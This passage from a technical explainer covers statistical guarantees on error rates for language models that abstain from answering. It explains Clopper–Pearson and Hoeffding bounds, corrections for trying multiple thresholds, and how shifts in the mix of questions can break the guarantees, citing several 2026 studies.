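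Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted answers is below 5%, and finds no errors in the accepted answers they mark. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted answers would be 0.95ⁿ. This is 0.051 for 58 answers and 0.048 for 59, so the developer needs at least 59 accepted answers. If the gate accepts 40% of answers, they have to mark about 148 to get that many. If one accepted answer is wrong, they need 93 accepted answers instead of 59.

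This calculation is a case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest error rate that would still give so few errors at least 5% of the time. Hoeffding's bound is simpler but looser:

upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(1/γ)/(2n)),

where γ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With no errors, it would take 600 accepted answers to support the same claim.

The 59 answers are enough only if the developer fixed the threshold beforehand. If the developer tries many thresholds and keeps the passing one that accepts the most answers, that threshold may have passed by chance. Dong and Shinnou's theorem corrects for this by dividing γ by the number of thresholds tried. With 20 thresholds, γ becomes 0.0025 and the number of accepted answers needed rises to 117. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) avoids this increase by choosing the threshold on one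 set of marked answers and checking it once on another.

Dong and Shinnou's published algorithm omits the division. They describe it as fixed-sequence testing, which tries thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure, but their algorithm continues after failures and keeps the last threshold that passes, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In their tests, average error rates were still mostly below the targets. With a 10% error limit on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B answered 83% of the questions with a 9.1% error rate using the Clopper–Pearson bound, and 74% with a 7.7% error rate using the Hoeffding bound. At a 5% limit, the Hoeffding bound gave no usable threshold in any of 100 random splits of the data.

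Some newer methods control the error rate on average over possible calibration sets, which lets them accept more answers. But *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact case in which one such method misses its target even though the new questions come from the same source as the calibration set. As the threshold loosens, each extra right answer improves the running result and each extra error worsens it, so the last threshold that looks safe may look safe only by chance. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) requires every stricter threshold to pass as well. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large calibration set, but with a 15% target, the error rates were 14.3% and 13.8% on two question sets.

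A developer can also use these bounds to check a model trained to abstain, by counting errors among the questions it answered. If the model fails the check and has only one answer rate, the developer has no threshold to tighten. The model from He and colleagues could be tested at several requested accuracies, with the same correction for multiple attempts.

### When the guarantee fails

All these guarantees assume that the new questions and the calibration questions are, in effect, random draws from the same source. The model, the prompt and the method of generating answers must also stay the same, as the failed calibrator transfers in an earlier section suggest.

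A change in the mix of questions alone can break the guarantee. Suppose 2% of the released answers on familiar subjects are wrong, and 20% of those on unfamiliar subjects. If 90% of the released answers in the calibration set concern familiar subjects, the overall error rate is 3.8%. If that share falls to half once the model is in use, the error rate rises to 11%, even though the model is as reliable as before on each kind of question.

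Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that changing the mixture of question groups made a single threshold exceed its error limit in up to 47% of trials. They set separate thresholds for groups such as subjects and levels of difficulty. On ARC-Challenge, this kept two of their three models within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. Each group also needs enough marked answers of its own, and the method doesn't protect groups missing from the calibration set.

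An acceptable average error rate can hide such failures. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports tests under changed conditions with a 10% error limit and 90% confidence. For one model, a gate based on uncertainty had an average error rate of 6.4% but exceeded the limit in 5 of 27 tests. A valid guarantee would allow an average of 2.7 tests over the limit, although the excess could be chance with so few tests. A developer can detect these failures only by continuing to grade a random sample of released answers from each important group of questions.
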